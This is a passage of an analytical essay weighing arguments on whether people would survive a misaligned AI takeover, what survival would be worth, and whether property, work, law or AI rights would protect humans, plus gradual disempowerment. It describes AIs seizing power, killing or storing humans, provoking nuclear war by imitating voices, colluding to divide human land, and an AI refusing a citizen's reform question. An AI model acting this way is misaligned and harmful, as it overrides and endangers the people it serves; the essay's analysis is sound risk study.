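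### Would caring a little be enough?

One commenter on Greenblatt's notes put the chance that AIs would care even slightly about people at no more than 10–15%. This included about 1% for preferences left over from training, 1% for trade with humans in other branches of the universe, and 5–10% for trade with aliens. The commenter thinks developers who could make an AI care about actual people would probably have prevented the takeover too, and that a failed attempt would more likely produce an AI satisfied with crude simulated humans praising its work. Combined with Greenblatt's 20% chance that slight caring would fail to save people from the AI's industry, this estimate leaves at most about a 12% chance that it would save them.

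The commenter gives the example of an AI that cares slightly about people. It counts killing a person as a loss of 1 and its own use of a star as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad as losing eight million stars, so the AI would give up the solar system to avoid it. But a galaxy can contain a hundred billion stars, so the AI would still kill everyone if sparing them meant losing even one such galaxy.

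Another commenter used fruit to make a similar objection. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches rather than setting aside 1% for apples. Similarly, an AI might mildly prefer a universe with humans in it but still find a better use for every galaxy.

Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of care, in which an AI would give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive even after learning how much else it could do with that billionth. People often care about others in this way, and he doubts that even fairly strict utilitarians would kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The fruit buyer only wants the best possible basket, whereas someone who refuses to kill for a galaxy does so because the victims already exist.

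The two sides seem to disagree about what a misaligned AI would care about. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to arrange matter in whatever way it likes best, which is very unlikely to include today's humans. Greenblatt and Christiano think it might also have some respect for the creatures already alive.

Christiano argues that humans, the only highly intelligent minds we know of, would give much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting weaker creatures. He thinks it would be odd to feel sure that AIs will care less than a trillionth as much about such creatures as about everything else. Like Davidson, he sees some hope in training, since developers reward AIs for appearing kind and have them imitate people, who are often kind.

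*niceness is unnatural* argues the opposite, on the grounds that human kindness depends on many details of how human minds work. A very different mind would probably differ in those details and end up with something people wouldn't recognise as niceness. In response to a similar argument, Christiano says that if many separate accidents made humans kinder, other minds have probably had helpful accidents too.

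Soares also doubts that an AI's kindness would take a form people wanted. He suspects that people who met a young alien species would want to teach it friendship instead of just granting its wishes. Similarly, he thinks an AI that was fond of humans might replace them with an improved version. Christiano thinks this makes kindness sound harder than it is, because people would normally try something else if the creatures they were helping told them the help was as bad as murder. After this exchange, Soares was somewhat more inclined to think that an AI might keep existing humans and change them to suit itself, but he still expected most forms of care to end with people dead.

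Christiano's case convinces me that we can't be nearly certain everyone would die, but it doesn't show that survival is likely. It relies on the kindness of one species, humans, which is a very small sample. The AI would also have already overridden what people wanted in order to take power, so it probably respects people less than the average AI does.

### How many people would die in the takeover itself?

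Cheap shelters would not help people who died before the AI had won. Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill more people, because it would find it harder to secure victory while they were alive. It might also kill most of the survivors to protect an incomplete hold on power. Christiano thinks the most likely cause of extinction is a conflict among AIs, in which a lead of a few days could decide which AI got most of the resources.

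Greenblatt was moderately persuaded by a comparison with human coups, which usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Commenters objected that coup leaders avoid massacres because they want people to rule and countries to trade with, and an AI might need neither. He replied that mass killing is risky because it provokes resistance, and that an AI steadily gaining power may do better to wait. This is a fair point about an AI with plenty of time, but less so about one whose makers are about to replace it.

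One commenter worried that an AI would start a nuclear war, perhaps just by imitating a few human voices convincingly, since it could survive with some working robots, factories and power plants. Greenblatt thought a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity, and the commenter agreed that their information about nuclear winter was out of date. The commenter also saw a reason for people to get somewhere safe beforehand. A wealthy person with a remote bunker might well outlive the residents of a capital city, but the bunker would offer little protection if the AI later boiled the oceans.

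Another reader of Greenblatt's notes expects about 89% of people to die, on average, if AIs take over. This reader doubts that many takeovers would stop halfway, because people facing death from the AI's industry would fight back, and the AI would then either lose or have a reason to kill the rest. Similarly, about half of fatal airliner crashes kill everyone on board, and few kill around half. The analogy is loose, since an AI could choose to stop killing once it had what it wanted. But it illustrates why an average death toll of 50% doesn't mean half of humanity is likely to survive, and Greenblatt's own average includes a one-in-four chance that everyone dies.

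### Don't rivals usually leave each other alone?

A more hopeful argument from nature is that creatures with conflicting goals rarely wipe each other out. Sometimes they cooperate. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young alone because the monkeys make it easier to catch rodents. Sometimes creatures avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do. Most often they ignore each other, as people ignore plankton.

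On this view, a more capable AI would not necessarily be more dangerous to people. It could kill them more easily, but it could also more easily avoid them, talk to them or get what it needed elsewhere. Without a reason to expect one more than the other, we should assume the usual pattern will continue.

Most of these examples, though real, don't resemble a takeover. The wolves and the monkeys are fairly close in strength, and each provides something the other can't easily replace. Humans protect bees because they need pollination, and might protect them less if machines could do it cheaply. Rival gangs often share a city because each can still hurt the other. After a takeover, people would by definition have almost no power to retaliate, and an AI with good robots might not need their help.

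People who hold no power under an AI can be compared to plankton, which humans rarely think about, but being ignored would not make them safe. Humans rarely think about the animals in a rainforest either, and have destroyed many of their homes. The danger depends on how much land and energy the stronger side's projects use and how much heat they produce. A tribe with stone axes and a modern logging company may be equally indifferent to a species of frog, but only the company is likely to wipe it out. Greater ability therefore increases the danger, because it usually comes with larger projects.

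Counting also makes the natural record look more peaceful than it is. Most pairs of species barely meet, so nearly any count will find that most leave each other alone. A fairer test would count only species that lived on land people wanted and couldn't stop them from taking it. A species can also do well even though many of its members are killed. Humans kill enormous numbers of mosquitoes without endangering mosquitoes as a whole.

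The argument does weaken the claim that conflict must end in extermination. An AI that only wanted to perfect its game of Go might use so little of the Earth that people hardly noticed it. But it would have to stay that modest, and its rivals and successors would have to be modest too.

### What would survival be worth?

People who survived could end up in very different circumstances. Greenblatt doubts that slight motivation on an AI's part would necessarily save the environment, since the AI could destroy every forest and keep people in shelters.

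| Outcome | What people would have | Likely cost to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads | A running digital copy of their minds, if the AI chose to run it | Perhaps a trillionth of its resources |
| Shelters | Their bodies, with food and air that the AI supplied | More than uploads, but well under a billionth |
| A reservation or alien zoo | Whatever its keeper thought suitable | Depends on its size, and a buyer might pay |
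| A preserved Earth | Roughly the natural world they have now | More than shelters, but probably still under a billionth |

Greenblatt later said that uploading people might save the AI less than this suggests, because it would still have to collect them before scanning them, much as it would before sheltering them.

People disagree about whether an upload would be the same person as the original, and some religious people might find uploading worse than dying. Greenblatt doesn't count uploading as death if the person agrees to it or would accept it after thinking it over. An AI could also store uploads without running them. Greenblatt counts an upload that never runs again as a death, but he thinks an AI with any motive to run the uploads would probably do so, because running them would take almost none of its resources.

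A commenter worried that stored copies would be easier to sell than a living population. Some aliens might want humans to be free, but others might only be curious about them and prefer an untouched sample. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he considers this close enough to death that he doesn't usually mention it when he warns people about AI. A curious buyer might also be satisfied with a few thousand humans, so most people alive today could die even if the species survived.

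Some survivors could still be better off than they would have been without the takeover. Greenblatt points out that, after the first few decades, the AI would give up far less by giving humanity an entire star than it had given up through the initial delay. But an AI might want to keep people alive without wanting to make them rich or comfortable, and it could then provide only a warm room and enough to eat.

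None of these outcomes clearly favours the people who used to be in charge. If the AI spared humans because it liked them, or because aliens would pay for them, it might have no reason to treat the head of the laboratory differently from a bus driver. Neither would have a say in how they lived. Even if the AI left Earth's forests and cities intact, people could not stop it if it later found a better use for the planet.

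## Would property or work give people a claim on an AI-run economy?

Most people today support themselves through wages, and some also have rent, dividends or a pension, so they don't depend on anyone's goodwill. Employers pay wages as long as they would rather pay than do without the worker, while rent depends on someone enforcing payment. Whether people would keep these incomes in an economy run by AIs depends partly on economics and partly on who could enforce ownership. No such economy has existed, so the evidence is limited to theory, hypothetical examples and a few historical comparisons.

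### Could people keep their jobs if AIs were better at everything?

The economist Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could still be hired for work that machines do better, because of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others would by doing it. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still employs the secretary, because typing would take time he could spend on deals.

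Smith applies this to an AI doctor. Suppose an amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour-long medical appointment, or $2,000 doing electrical engineering instead. A human doctor produces only $200 in the appointment. If the AI sees the patient, it gains $1,000 and gives up $2,000. If the human sees the patient while the AI does the engineering, they produce $2,200. The human doctor therefore keeps the job despite being five times worse at it.

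Readers often reply that computing power will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that a richer society would also find more valuable uses for AI, so diverting it from its best use would mean giving up more. Some limit on computing power would still force people to choose how to use it.

The argument shows that people would have something useful to do, but not that it would pay enough to live on. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but this didn't save them when the car arrived. Smith explains that their food had become cheaper, but city land for stables and the human effort of looking after them were worth more in other uses. He therefore adds the condition that something must limit the amount of AI without also limiting people. A shortage of computing power could do this, since nobody needs chips to stay alive, but people do need energy and land. When he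 republished the essay in 2026, he stressed this condition and recommended some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres use.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it might have people maintain its servers, because controlling repair robots would use chips that could be finding primes. In exchange, it could give them vaccine formulas, which take it little effort to produce. If it is short of energy, it will do the repairs itself, because it uses less energy than a person would. It would also have good reason to take the world's power supply and leave people without any.

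Smith thinks chips are more likely than energy to be in short supply. The cost of a chip factory has doubled roughly every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making chips expensive. But that trend comes from factories that people build and run. AIs that were better than people at every task would also be better at building chip factories, and might keep building them until they ran short of land or power.

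*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* (Am I Stronger Yet?) adds that workers usually handle something valuable. A hospital wouldn't want a human surgeon if an AI lost fewer patients, and a delivery company wouldn't trust a human with its van if an AI crashed less often. Explaining a job to a person might also take longer than having an AI do it. One reader replied that AIs might be so busy with fusion research that hardly anyone could afford one as a surgeon. Human surgeons would then still have work, but only while AIs were that scarce.

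Past wages are a poor guide to wages once AI can do any human job. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, accepts that two centuries of automation have raised average wages, but thinks such AI might lower them. Smith cites a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages fall abruptly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task that only people could do. Until then, people's work makes the machines more productive. If the model is right, workers could be earning good wages shortly before the fall.

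### What happens when an AI wants the same plot of land?

An example with invented numbers shows why Smith's condition matters. A worker needs one plot of land to live on and earns 10 units a year. An AI using the same plot would produce 1,000. AIs competing for the plot will bid the rent up to nearly 1,000 units, which the worker can't pay. He is as good at his job as before, and may still have a comparative advantage in it, but he can't afford anywhere to live.

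| What the person owns | Yearly wage | Yearly rent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No land | 10 | Owes nearly 1,000 | Has to leave |
| One plot, where they live | 10 | None | Lives as before |
| Two plots | 10 | Receives nearly 1,000 | Becomes rich |

Anyone who owns land they don't need to live on can collect about 100 times a worker's wage in rent. Someone who owns only one plot could collect that rent only by moving out, and would then have to rent another plot at the same price.

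A shortage of chips would change this. With 1,000 plots but only enough chips to fill 100 of them, landowners would compete for a few AI tenants, and rents would stay low enough for people to pay. So work gives people a claim on the economy only if the AIs run short of something people don't need, such as chips. Owning spare land gives people a claim even when the AIs want all the land, provided somebody makes the AIs pay for it.

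Governments could protect people without land. Smith expects most of them to tax the owners of AI or limit its energy use before letting people starve. He also mentions cases where markets sent resources elsewhere while local people went short, including Indian famines in the late 1800s that cash-crop farming is thought to have made worse. *Am I Stronger Yet?* points out that this shifts the argument from economics to politics. Comparative advantage was supposed to guarantee people a living, but now they are relying on a government that can still give orders to AIs and their owners.

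### Would today's owners own the new economy?

Even if owners can enforce their claims, their assets might grow too slowly to keep them ahead. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) notes that industrialists began with much less wealth than the landowning class but quickly overtook it, because industry gave higher returns and could grow much further. For example, a fortune of 100 that grows by 3% a year reaches about 181 after 20 years, while a fortune of 1 that grows by 30% a year reaches about 190. The first owner is richer than before but no longer has the larger fortune. The essay predicts that ownership of AI systems or computing power will overtake today's assets in a similar way.

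Dwarkesh Patel and Philip Trammell argue that wages have risen as machines accumulated because people had to operate the machines, according to Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. Once AI can replace those people, they expect nearly everything to eventually belong to those who were richest at the time, or to their heirs, and especially to those who save the most and invest for the long run. The two predictions are compatible if some of the rich buy the right assets early enough. Patel and Trammell recommend a worldwide progressive tax on capital to prevent this concentration.

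*Stratechery* is more hopeful about work, because people may always want art, conversation and love from other people. This seems likely, but such work would support people only while they could pay one another. Musicians who rented their land, for example, could buy tickets to one another's concerts and still lose the land if an AI offered its owners 1,000 a plot.

Spreading ownership more widely would give more people a claim. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares state investment funds with schemes that give citizens shares directly. A fund can vote at shareholder meetings on the public's behalf and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Citizens with their own shares can do both without relying on the state. But both arrangements work only as long as the company obeys its shareholders and the AIs obey the company.

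### Why might AIs respect human property?

Robin Hanson argues that AIs would need property law for their own sake. In Overcoming Bias' *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares the distant future to a country one might retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care less about the locals' values than about whether the locals will rob them. If AIs settle disputes with people under the same law they use among themselves, he thinks people could live comfortably off their property in a very strange world.

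*Might law save us from uncaring AI* examines why law might protect people from such an AI, describing it as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being robbed. An AI that wanted to rob people would have to recruit a majority, weighted by power, without anyone reporting the plan. Its recruits would also have to consider whether they could be robbed next, because a majority that has robbed one minority can more easily rob another.

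People might be safer owning a small share of property than a large one, because AIs would gain less by taking it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people own 1% of everything and 100 equally strong AIs own 0.99% each. If the AIs seize the human share and divide it equally, each ends up with 1%. An AI would be worse off on average if the seizure gave it more than a 1% chance of losing everything later. If people owned half of everything instead, the seizure would double each AI's property, and each would gain on average as long as that later risk was below 50%.

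The protection is much weaker if there is an obvious line between people and AIs, because the AIs could then rob people and reasonably expect the robbery to go no further. *Might law save us* recommends one legal system for everybody, along with many different kinds of AI and mixtures of human and machine, so that no line stands out. It also accepts that an agent stronger than everyone else combined has no need to worry about the law, and that three agents who together held half the power could organise a robbery far more easily than millions could.

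History gives some support to both the theory and the worry. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized its victims' assets and used the money to find more victims. Many of the victims were wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchant, because they couldn't collect a debt from someone in prison. Robbing a minority damaged the wider economy, as the theory predicts, but that damage didn't protect the victims.

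Barnett's *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes how people might live if the law held. It uses "peaceful human disempowerment" to mean that people's share of wealth, prestige and authority falls without violence and without the loss of all their rights. People could live on their investments, as many retired people do now. If they went from owning all of an economy of 100 to owning 1% of an economy of a million, they would be 100 times richer but have very little influence. A comment on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* accepts that people would probably lose most of their influence even with strict regulation, but argues that this isn't necessarily bad, since AIs might deserve a say in the future as much as our children do.

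This comparison leaves out protections that retired people have. They can vote, they have children, and the workers who support them expect to grow old too, whereas no AI expects to become human. The humans in Barnett's comparison would have to rely on the AIs' need for a shared law, which might be enough among many AIs of similar strength but not under a single dominant one.

### Could legal rights for AIs make peace worth more than conflict?

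Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs a reason to protect the legal system before they are strong enough to ignore it. A company can currently switch off or retrain its AI whenever it likes, and the AI has no legal right to keep anything it earns. They argue that this puts people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means attacking the other side.

Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing power, and whichever side didn't deliver would have to pay damages. Each exchange is small enough for an ordinary court to enforce. A treaty not to attack would be useless, because if the AI broke it and won, no court would remain to enforce it.

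In their model, a successful attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000, while each exchange is worth 3 to both sides.

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans trade** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3 each, and they can trade again |

After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both will prefer peace. They also cite evidence that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial they cite, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

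The model supports a weaker conclusion than this. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking (1,000) than by trading (0), so war remains a stable outcome alongside peace. For peace, each side has to trust the other to trade, and legal rights might encourage that trust but can't ensure it.

The AI also has to expect the trading to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out any discount for later rewards and suggest that including one would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange has a constant chance δ of leading to another, the expected total is

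3 / (1 − δ),

which is above 5,000 only if δ is more than 99.94%. Below that, no number of exchanges is enough. The AI has to expect about 1,667 exchanges on average, which would take four and a half years at one a day but many centuries at one a year. The numbers are only illustrations, as Salib and Goldstein say themselves. What matters is whether an AI expects future trade with people to be worth more than everything it could take from them now.

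That again depends on whether people have anything to sell. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their scheme fails if human labour becomes worthless or uses up whatever the AIs are short of. People could still sell land and other resources, but only once. Salib and Goldstein also wouldn't give AIs a right to improve themselves, because a sudden jump in ability could make attacking people more attractive than trading with them. The proposal therefore seems most useful in an early period, when people still do valuable work and attacking them would be risky.

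### Would AIs trade with people who were much weaker?

Katja Grace (2023) disputes the common argument that an AI wouldn't trade with people because people don't trade with ants. She thinks the comparison is misleading, because ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as clearing pipes and chasing other insects off crops. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5. Human cleaners cost about $35 an hour. We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay.

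We don't trade with ants because we can't talk to them. AIs can talk to people, so that obstacle wouldn't stop AIs from trading with us. Being much stronger doesn't rule out trade either, since the stronger side can't get a service such as floor cleaning by stealing. But Grace concedes that ants can do things people can't, and that people may eventually have no such advantage over AIs. People might then be less useful to AIs than ants would be to us if we could talk to them.

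Grace adds that even an unskilled creature can be worth paying to get out of the way, but the payment might be small. In the earlier example of the plot of land, an AI has to offer close to 1,000 a year if a court protects the owner. Without a court, the AI might still trade, but it only has to offer slightly less than the cost of removing the owner by force, however much the land is worth. If that cost is 5, the owner might get 4.

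### What would be left of these claims after a seizure of power?

Some writers doubt that ownership would survive superintelligence. *On Owning Galaxies* criticises the idea that today's shareholders will own the galaxy for assuming that companies and property law will continue while everything else changes. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* likewise allows that AI might make normal property relations meaningless.

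A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* argues that shareholders might keep their claim on the economy if AIs follow their developers' published instructions. Those instructions tell AIs to obey the law, the officials and executives in charge are rich people who benefit from the present system, and nobody would have much time to design another, so money might survive by default. Another commenter replies that new elites have often displaced old ones at such times, as barbarian lords displaced Roman patricians. Shareholders can vote at a company meeting but can't retrain the company's AI, so the people who can retrain it would have a large advantage in a conflict with shareholders.

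Owning shares would help people under a misaligned AI only if the AI happened to care about share ownership. Even the defender of shareholders says that if AI is misaligned, "obviously nobody gets anything". That is too strong because, as a third commenter points out, AIs can be misaligned in many ways. One might care slightly about people or, as the previous sections discussed, keep a promise to its helpers. But anything shareholders received for those reasons would be a gift, not something their shares entitled them to.

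| Basis of the claim | AIs gain wealth lawfully | A person seizes power through AIs | AIs seize power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Lasts while AIs are short of something people don't need | The same, if the ruler lets people keep their wages | Lasts until machines can replace the workers, with no court to make the AIs pay |
| Land and shares | Strong while courts can enforce them | Depends on the ruler | Worth what the AIs choose to pay |
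| Shared law | Strongest with many AIs of similar power | Weak, since the ruler can change the law | Very weak under one AI, uncertain under several |
| Trade under AI rights | The case that Salib and Goldstein have in mind | Depends on whether the ruler keeps the courts | The AIs have already chosen to attack |

Human owners would have the best chance of keeping their property after a seizure if several AIs took power together and none could defeat the rest. The AIs would need some way to divide the world, and they might keep the existing land registers, including human titles, because reopening them could start a dangerous fight among the AIs over every piece of land. But they could also agree to divide up only the land humans own. That agreement would be easy to reach because the AIs would already have distinguished themselves from humans when they took power together.

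## Who benefits if human institutions lose power without a seizure?

Human owners could also lose their say without anyone conspiring against them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture even if no AI ever planned to take power, because companies, governments and households would hand work to AIs that did it better or more cheaply. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that decisions that are each sensible can together weaken the institutions through which people object to things and change them. People might then keep formal authority that no longer had much effect.

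The owners of AIs and the officials who use them would probably gain first. Critics of the argument mostly accept this, and they accept that many other people could lose out, but they dispute whether the owners and officials would eventually lose power too.

### Why have institutions served people so far?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions have looked after people partly because they needed them. A factory owner who despises his workers still has to pay them enough to turn up, and a government that cares little about its citizens still needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. If AIs could fill all these roles, people would lose a form of bargaining power that most of them never had to use deliberately, and ordinary people could fare worse without anyone becoming crueller.

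In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies mostly make what ordinary people want to buy. If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, companies would earn more by selling to governments, the owners of AI and each other. The economy could grow quickly while producing more data centres and fewer things for people who used to live on wages.

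Competition might prevent a manager from keeping human staff. A commenter in a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong compares two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One pays a person $5,000 and spends the rest on five AI workers, while the other has ten AI workers and no people. If each AI does as much as the person, the first company gets the work of six people and the second gets the work of ten. Investors will prefer the second company, which can then cut its prices until the first goes bankrupt. This applies only to jobs that AIs can do completely.

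The same change could make governments less responsive to citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, predicts that once AIs have displaced workers, states will collect most of their revenue from AI capital and so have less reason to look after citizens. Politicians might also ask AIs which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. Citizens could still vote, but their representatives might not understand the laws they were passing.

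Culture has depended on people in a more basic way, because only living people could pass it on. An ideology that led its followers to starve usually died out. AIs could write songs, sermons and news for an ideology whether or not it kept anyone alive. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this point but rejects much of the rest of the argument. It replies that people would still choose what to watch and read, and would copy those who were visibly doing well.

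Their choices might not protect them if AIs had also shaped what they wanted. But AI could also make it cheaper to argue the other side. The French court read Voltaire partly because few defenders of the aristocracy were as witty. If anyone could get excellent writing for almost nothing, a small group defending human influence might be able to match a much richer group opposing it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could lead someone to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that wasn't really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of forming false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Some users sent romantic messages written entirely by Claude and later regretted it.

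Moderate and severe risks seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this trend comes only from conversations that users chose to rate, and the people rating them may have changed over that period. The research also concerns individuals, so it can't show whether governments or companies are becoming less responsive to what people want. Its most relevant finding may be that users gave a thumbs-up to the riskier conversations more often than to others. If people enjoy having an AI decide for them, customers' choices will do less to keep culture in line with their interests than *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts.

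### Would losses in one area cause losses in the others?

Kulveit and colleagues think people would struggle to use one kind of influence to protect another. For example, a government might try to save jobs by taxing companies that replace their workers. Those companies could use the wages they save to fund lobbying and AI-written campaigns that describe human workers as slow and unsafe. The government may also depend on the same companies for revenue and for the systems that collect it. If the tax fails, the companies replace more workers and have even more to spend on the next campaign.

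The connections could also work in people's favour. Voters who still have money can support parties that protect their income, and that income lets them pay for news and entertainment they think is good for them. The three areas start out fairly responsive to people, so a theory that they reinforce one another doesn't predict decline unless something also makes them less responsive, strongly enough to overcome that reinforcement. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would do this, since companies and countries that kept people involved would fall behind those that didn't.

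Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. They leave out strikes, protest movements, backlash at elections and open conflict, although millions of people who had lost their jobs would presumably react. People who expect AI to make them powerless might even cause a political crisis while they still have power, just as customers who expect a healthy bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an abrupt break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI.

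This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline that nobody resists. But Jedlička offers his historical comparisons as ways to find possible futures, and they don't show that resistance would succeed. A government facing riots might buy AI-run police sooner than it had planned. The conflict could therefore stop people from losing influence or speed up the loss, depending partly on whether they acted while the government still needed them.

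### What do oil-rich states suggest?

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a future economy run by AIs with today's "rentier states", whose governments get most of their money from oil or other resources and rely little on their citizens' work. In an ordinary economy, a government has reason to build schools because educated workers pay more tax, and a company may offer free laundry to attract staff. Drago and Laine fear that such investments in people will stop once AIs bring in the money.

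Drago's earlier essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia, Norway and Oman as rentier states. Norwegians can vote their government out, and their oil money goes into a large public investment fund. Saudis receive free health care but can't vote out the king. Venezuela's economy collapsed despite its enormous oil reserves. People in a rentier state can therefore have both comfort and political control, comfort alone, or neither.

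Comparisons across countries give the theory some support. *The Oil Curse* (Michael Ross, 2012) found that oil states were about 50% more likely than other countries to be autocracies and more than twice as likely to have civil wars. But oil states may also differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) therefore followed individual countries over long periods, some back to the nineteenth century. It found that countries didn't become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some results suggested that they became more democratic.

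Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that oil began to hold back democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies. If they are right, who collects the money from a resource matters more than how much it brings in. This suggests that citizens would be in most danger if AI profits went straight to a government or a few companies, and in less if many people received them directly.

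The oil comparison may be too pessimistic, because many rich countries would enter an AI economy with working courts and elections, much as Norway had been a democracy for decades before it found a major oil field in 1969. It may also be too optimistic, because a sufficiently capable AI might replace workers such as police officers, whereas Norway still needed its people as nurses, soldiers and taxpayers after it found oil.

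Governments may also look after people to prevent a revolt. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) models a ruling elite that hands over just enough to make revolution not worth attempting. The model isn't about AI, but a simplified version with invented numbers shows how AI could affect the result. Suppose a successful revolt would give ordinary people 80 of the 100 the economy produces, and revolting costs them 10 whether or not it succeeds. If they have an even chance of winning, a revolt is worth 0.5 × 80 − 10 = 30 to them, so the elite has to leave them with at least 30. If AI-run police cut their chance to 20%, the elite has to leave them only 6, and at 12.5% it doesn't have to leave them anything.

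*Crisis without Collapse* cites research by Aidt and Jensen showing that between 1820 and 1938 European governments tended to extend the vote when revolution seemed more likely. In the 1880s, Bismarck introduced social insurance in Germany while banning the socialist party whose supporters he hoped to win over. A ruler who makes promises out of fear may not keep them after the threat of revolt passes, so people have tried to secure such promises through votes and legal rights.

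Votes and rights have often outlasted the danger that produced them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on this when it argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and could direct help to those who lose their jobs. This is reasonable to expect in the early years but harder to judge for later ones. Governments that kept such promises in the past also needed workers and soldiers, and history doesn't show whether the promises or that need mattered more. People would therefore be wise to secure shares, taxes and legal protections while employers and governments still need people, and *Position* calls for an early tax on AI for the same reason.

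### Would the early winners keep their power?

A company owner who replaces staff with AIs saves money immediately, and a minister who uses them gets reports in minutes instead of weeks. Both are worse off later, when they can't judge the AIs' work or manage without it.

| | Owners and officials | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs take over many tasks** | Higher profits, faster administration and fewer strikes | Cheaper goods and better services, but less bargaining power |
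| **Institutions can't run without AIs** | Wealth and office, but little ability to check what the AIs tell them | An income that depends on shares, benefits or goodwill |
| **The AIs' decisions no longer depend on any human (disputed)** | Titles and account balances with little effect | The same lack of influence, probably with less comfort |

Suppose a minister suspects that the AI running the pension system is quietly favouring some regions. She would have to rely on other AIs to investigate, and switching the system off would stop millions of payments. If she no longer has staff who could process the payments by hand, she may reasonably decide to leave the system running and hope she is wrong.

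A person who depends on AIs may still have power. One forum commenter noted that shareholders already have little idea of what their companies are doing, yet the companies still pay them. Many chief executives don't understand most of their company's work either. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AIs did all the work and owned nothing, all income would go to the AIs' owners, who could ask AIs to invest it for them. Even if AIs earned good wages, a government could tax those wages and give people the money. The result might be extremely unequal, but some humans would still be in charge.

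British monarchs show that someone can keep a title and lose the power that once went with it. The tax authority still collects money in the King's name, though he doesn't decide how to spend it. The loss was partly forced. Parliament fought and executed Charles I, and an invasion supported by leading English politicians drove out James II. Later monarchs, who knew what had happened to them, gave up power more peacefully. The history therefore resembles an AI takeover in a few countries, followed by surrender in others, at least as much as it resembles a gradual handover.

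*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies would lose control if their AIs were loyal and truthful. It argues that these leaders would have plenty of warning and strong reasons to cooperate, and would be few enough to negotiate. Even if their countries competed fiercely, they could retreat to bunkers while their AIs competed, and collect the proceeds afterwards. The essay guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

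The leaders might accept the loss knowingly. An elderly executive could take a deal that made him rich for the next hundred years and then left everything to his AI. Others, including some who cared about what happened after their deaths, might have to take similar deals to keep up. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to share the benefits, and each could hold out for more. These possibilities make it less certain that a small elite would keep power, but they require nearly all its members to give it up when they could have kept it.

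### Would loyal AIs prevent the loss?

Greenblatt raised the main objection in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. If developers could reliably make an AI serve a particular person, at little extra cost, that person could ask it whether a new arrangement would leave them powerless and what to do about it. Greenblatt finds it hard to believe that very powerful people would never ask, or would ignore the answer. He worries that some would use loyal AIs to gain power over everyone else, but at least those people would benefit.

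*Gradual Disempowerment* replies that companies and governments, not individuals, would develop and use most AIs. An AI aligned to a ministry might protect the ministry's budget and procedures even when they served neither the minister nor the public. One of its authors thinks prime ministers and chief executives already spend much of their time serving their institutions in exchange for status and money. If a citizen asked a well-behaved AI how to reform a government that was ignoring people, the AI might refuse because its rules forbade it to help destabilise the state.

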